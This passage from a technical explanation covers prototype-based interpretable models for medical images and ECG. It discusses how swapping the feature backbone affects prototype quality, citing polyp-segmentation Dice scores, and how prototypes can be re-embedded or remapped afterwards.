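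Replacing the backbone makes the old vectors meaningless, and new prototypes may not work as well. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis ran their method on two transformers of the same design, one pretrained on five million digestive-tract pictures and the other on ImageNet. The Dice score for outlining polyps, where 1 is perfect overlap, was 0.82 with the specialised backbone and 0.64 with the general one. A linear classifier's score on the same features fell only from 0.84 to 0.71, so the prototypes depended more on the choice of backbone. Similarly, *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026) reports an advantage on one dataset with the frozen backbone DINOv2-giant that did not recur with MetaCLIP-H.

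A projected prototype still has its source example when the backbone changes. An engineer can pass the same ECG window or image through the new backbone and use the resulting vector as the new prototype. The user then sees the same example as before, but different windows may be similar to it in the new backbone's feature space, so the engineer has to compare the old and new activations on the same recordings. The prototypes in ProtoSSL's original bank and in ProtoQuant have no single source example, so the engineer has to fit a map between the old and new feature spaces or learn new prototypes.
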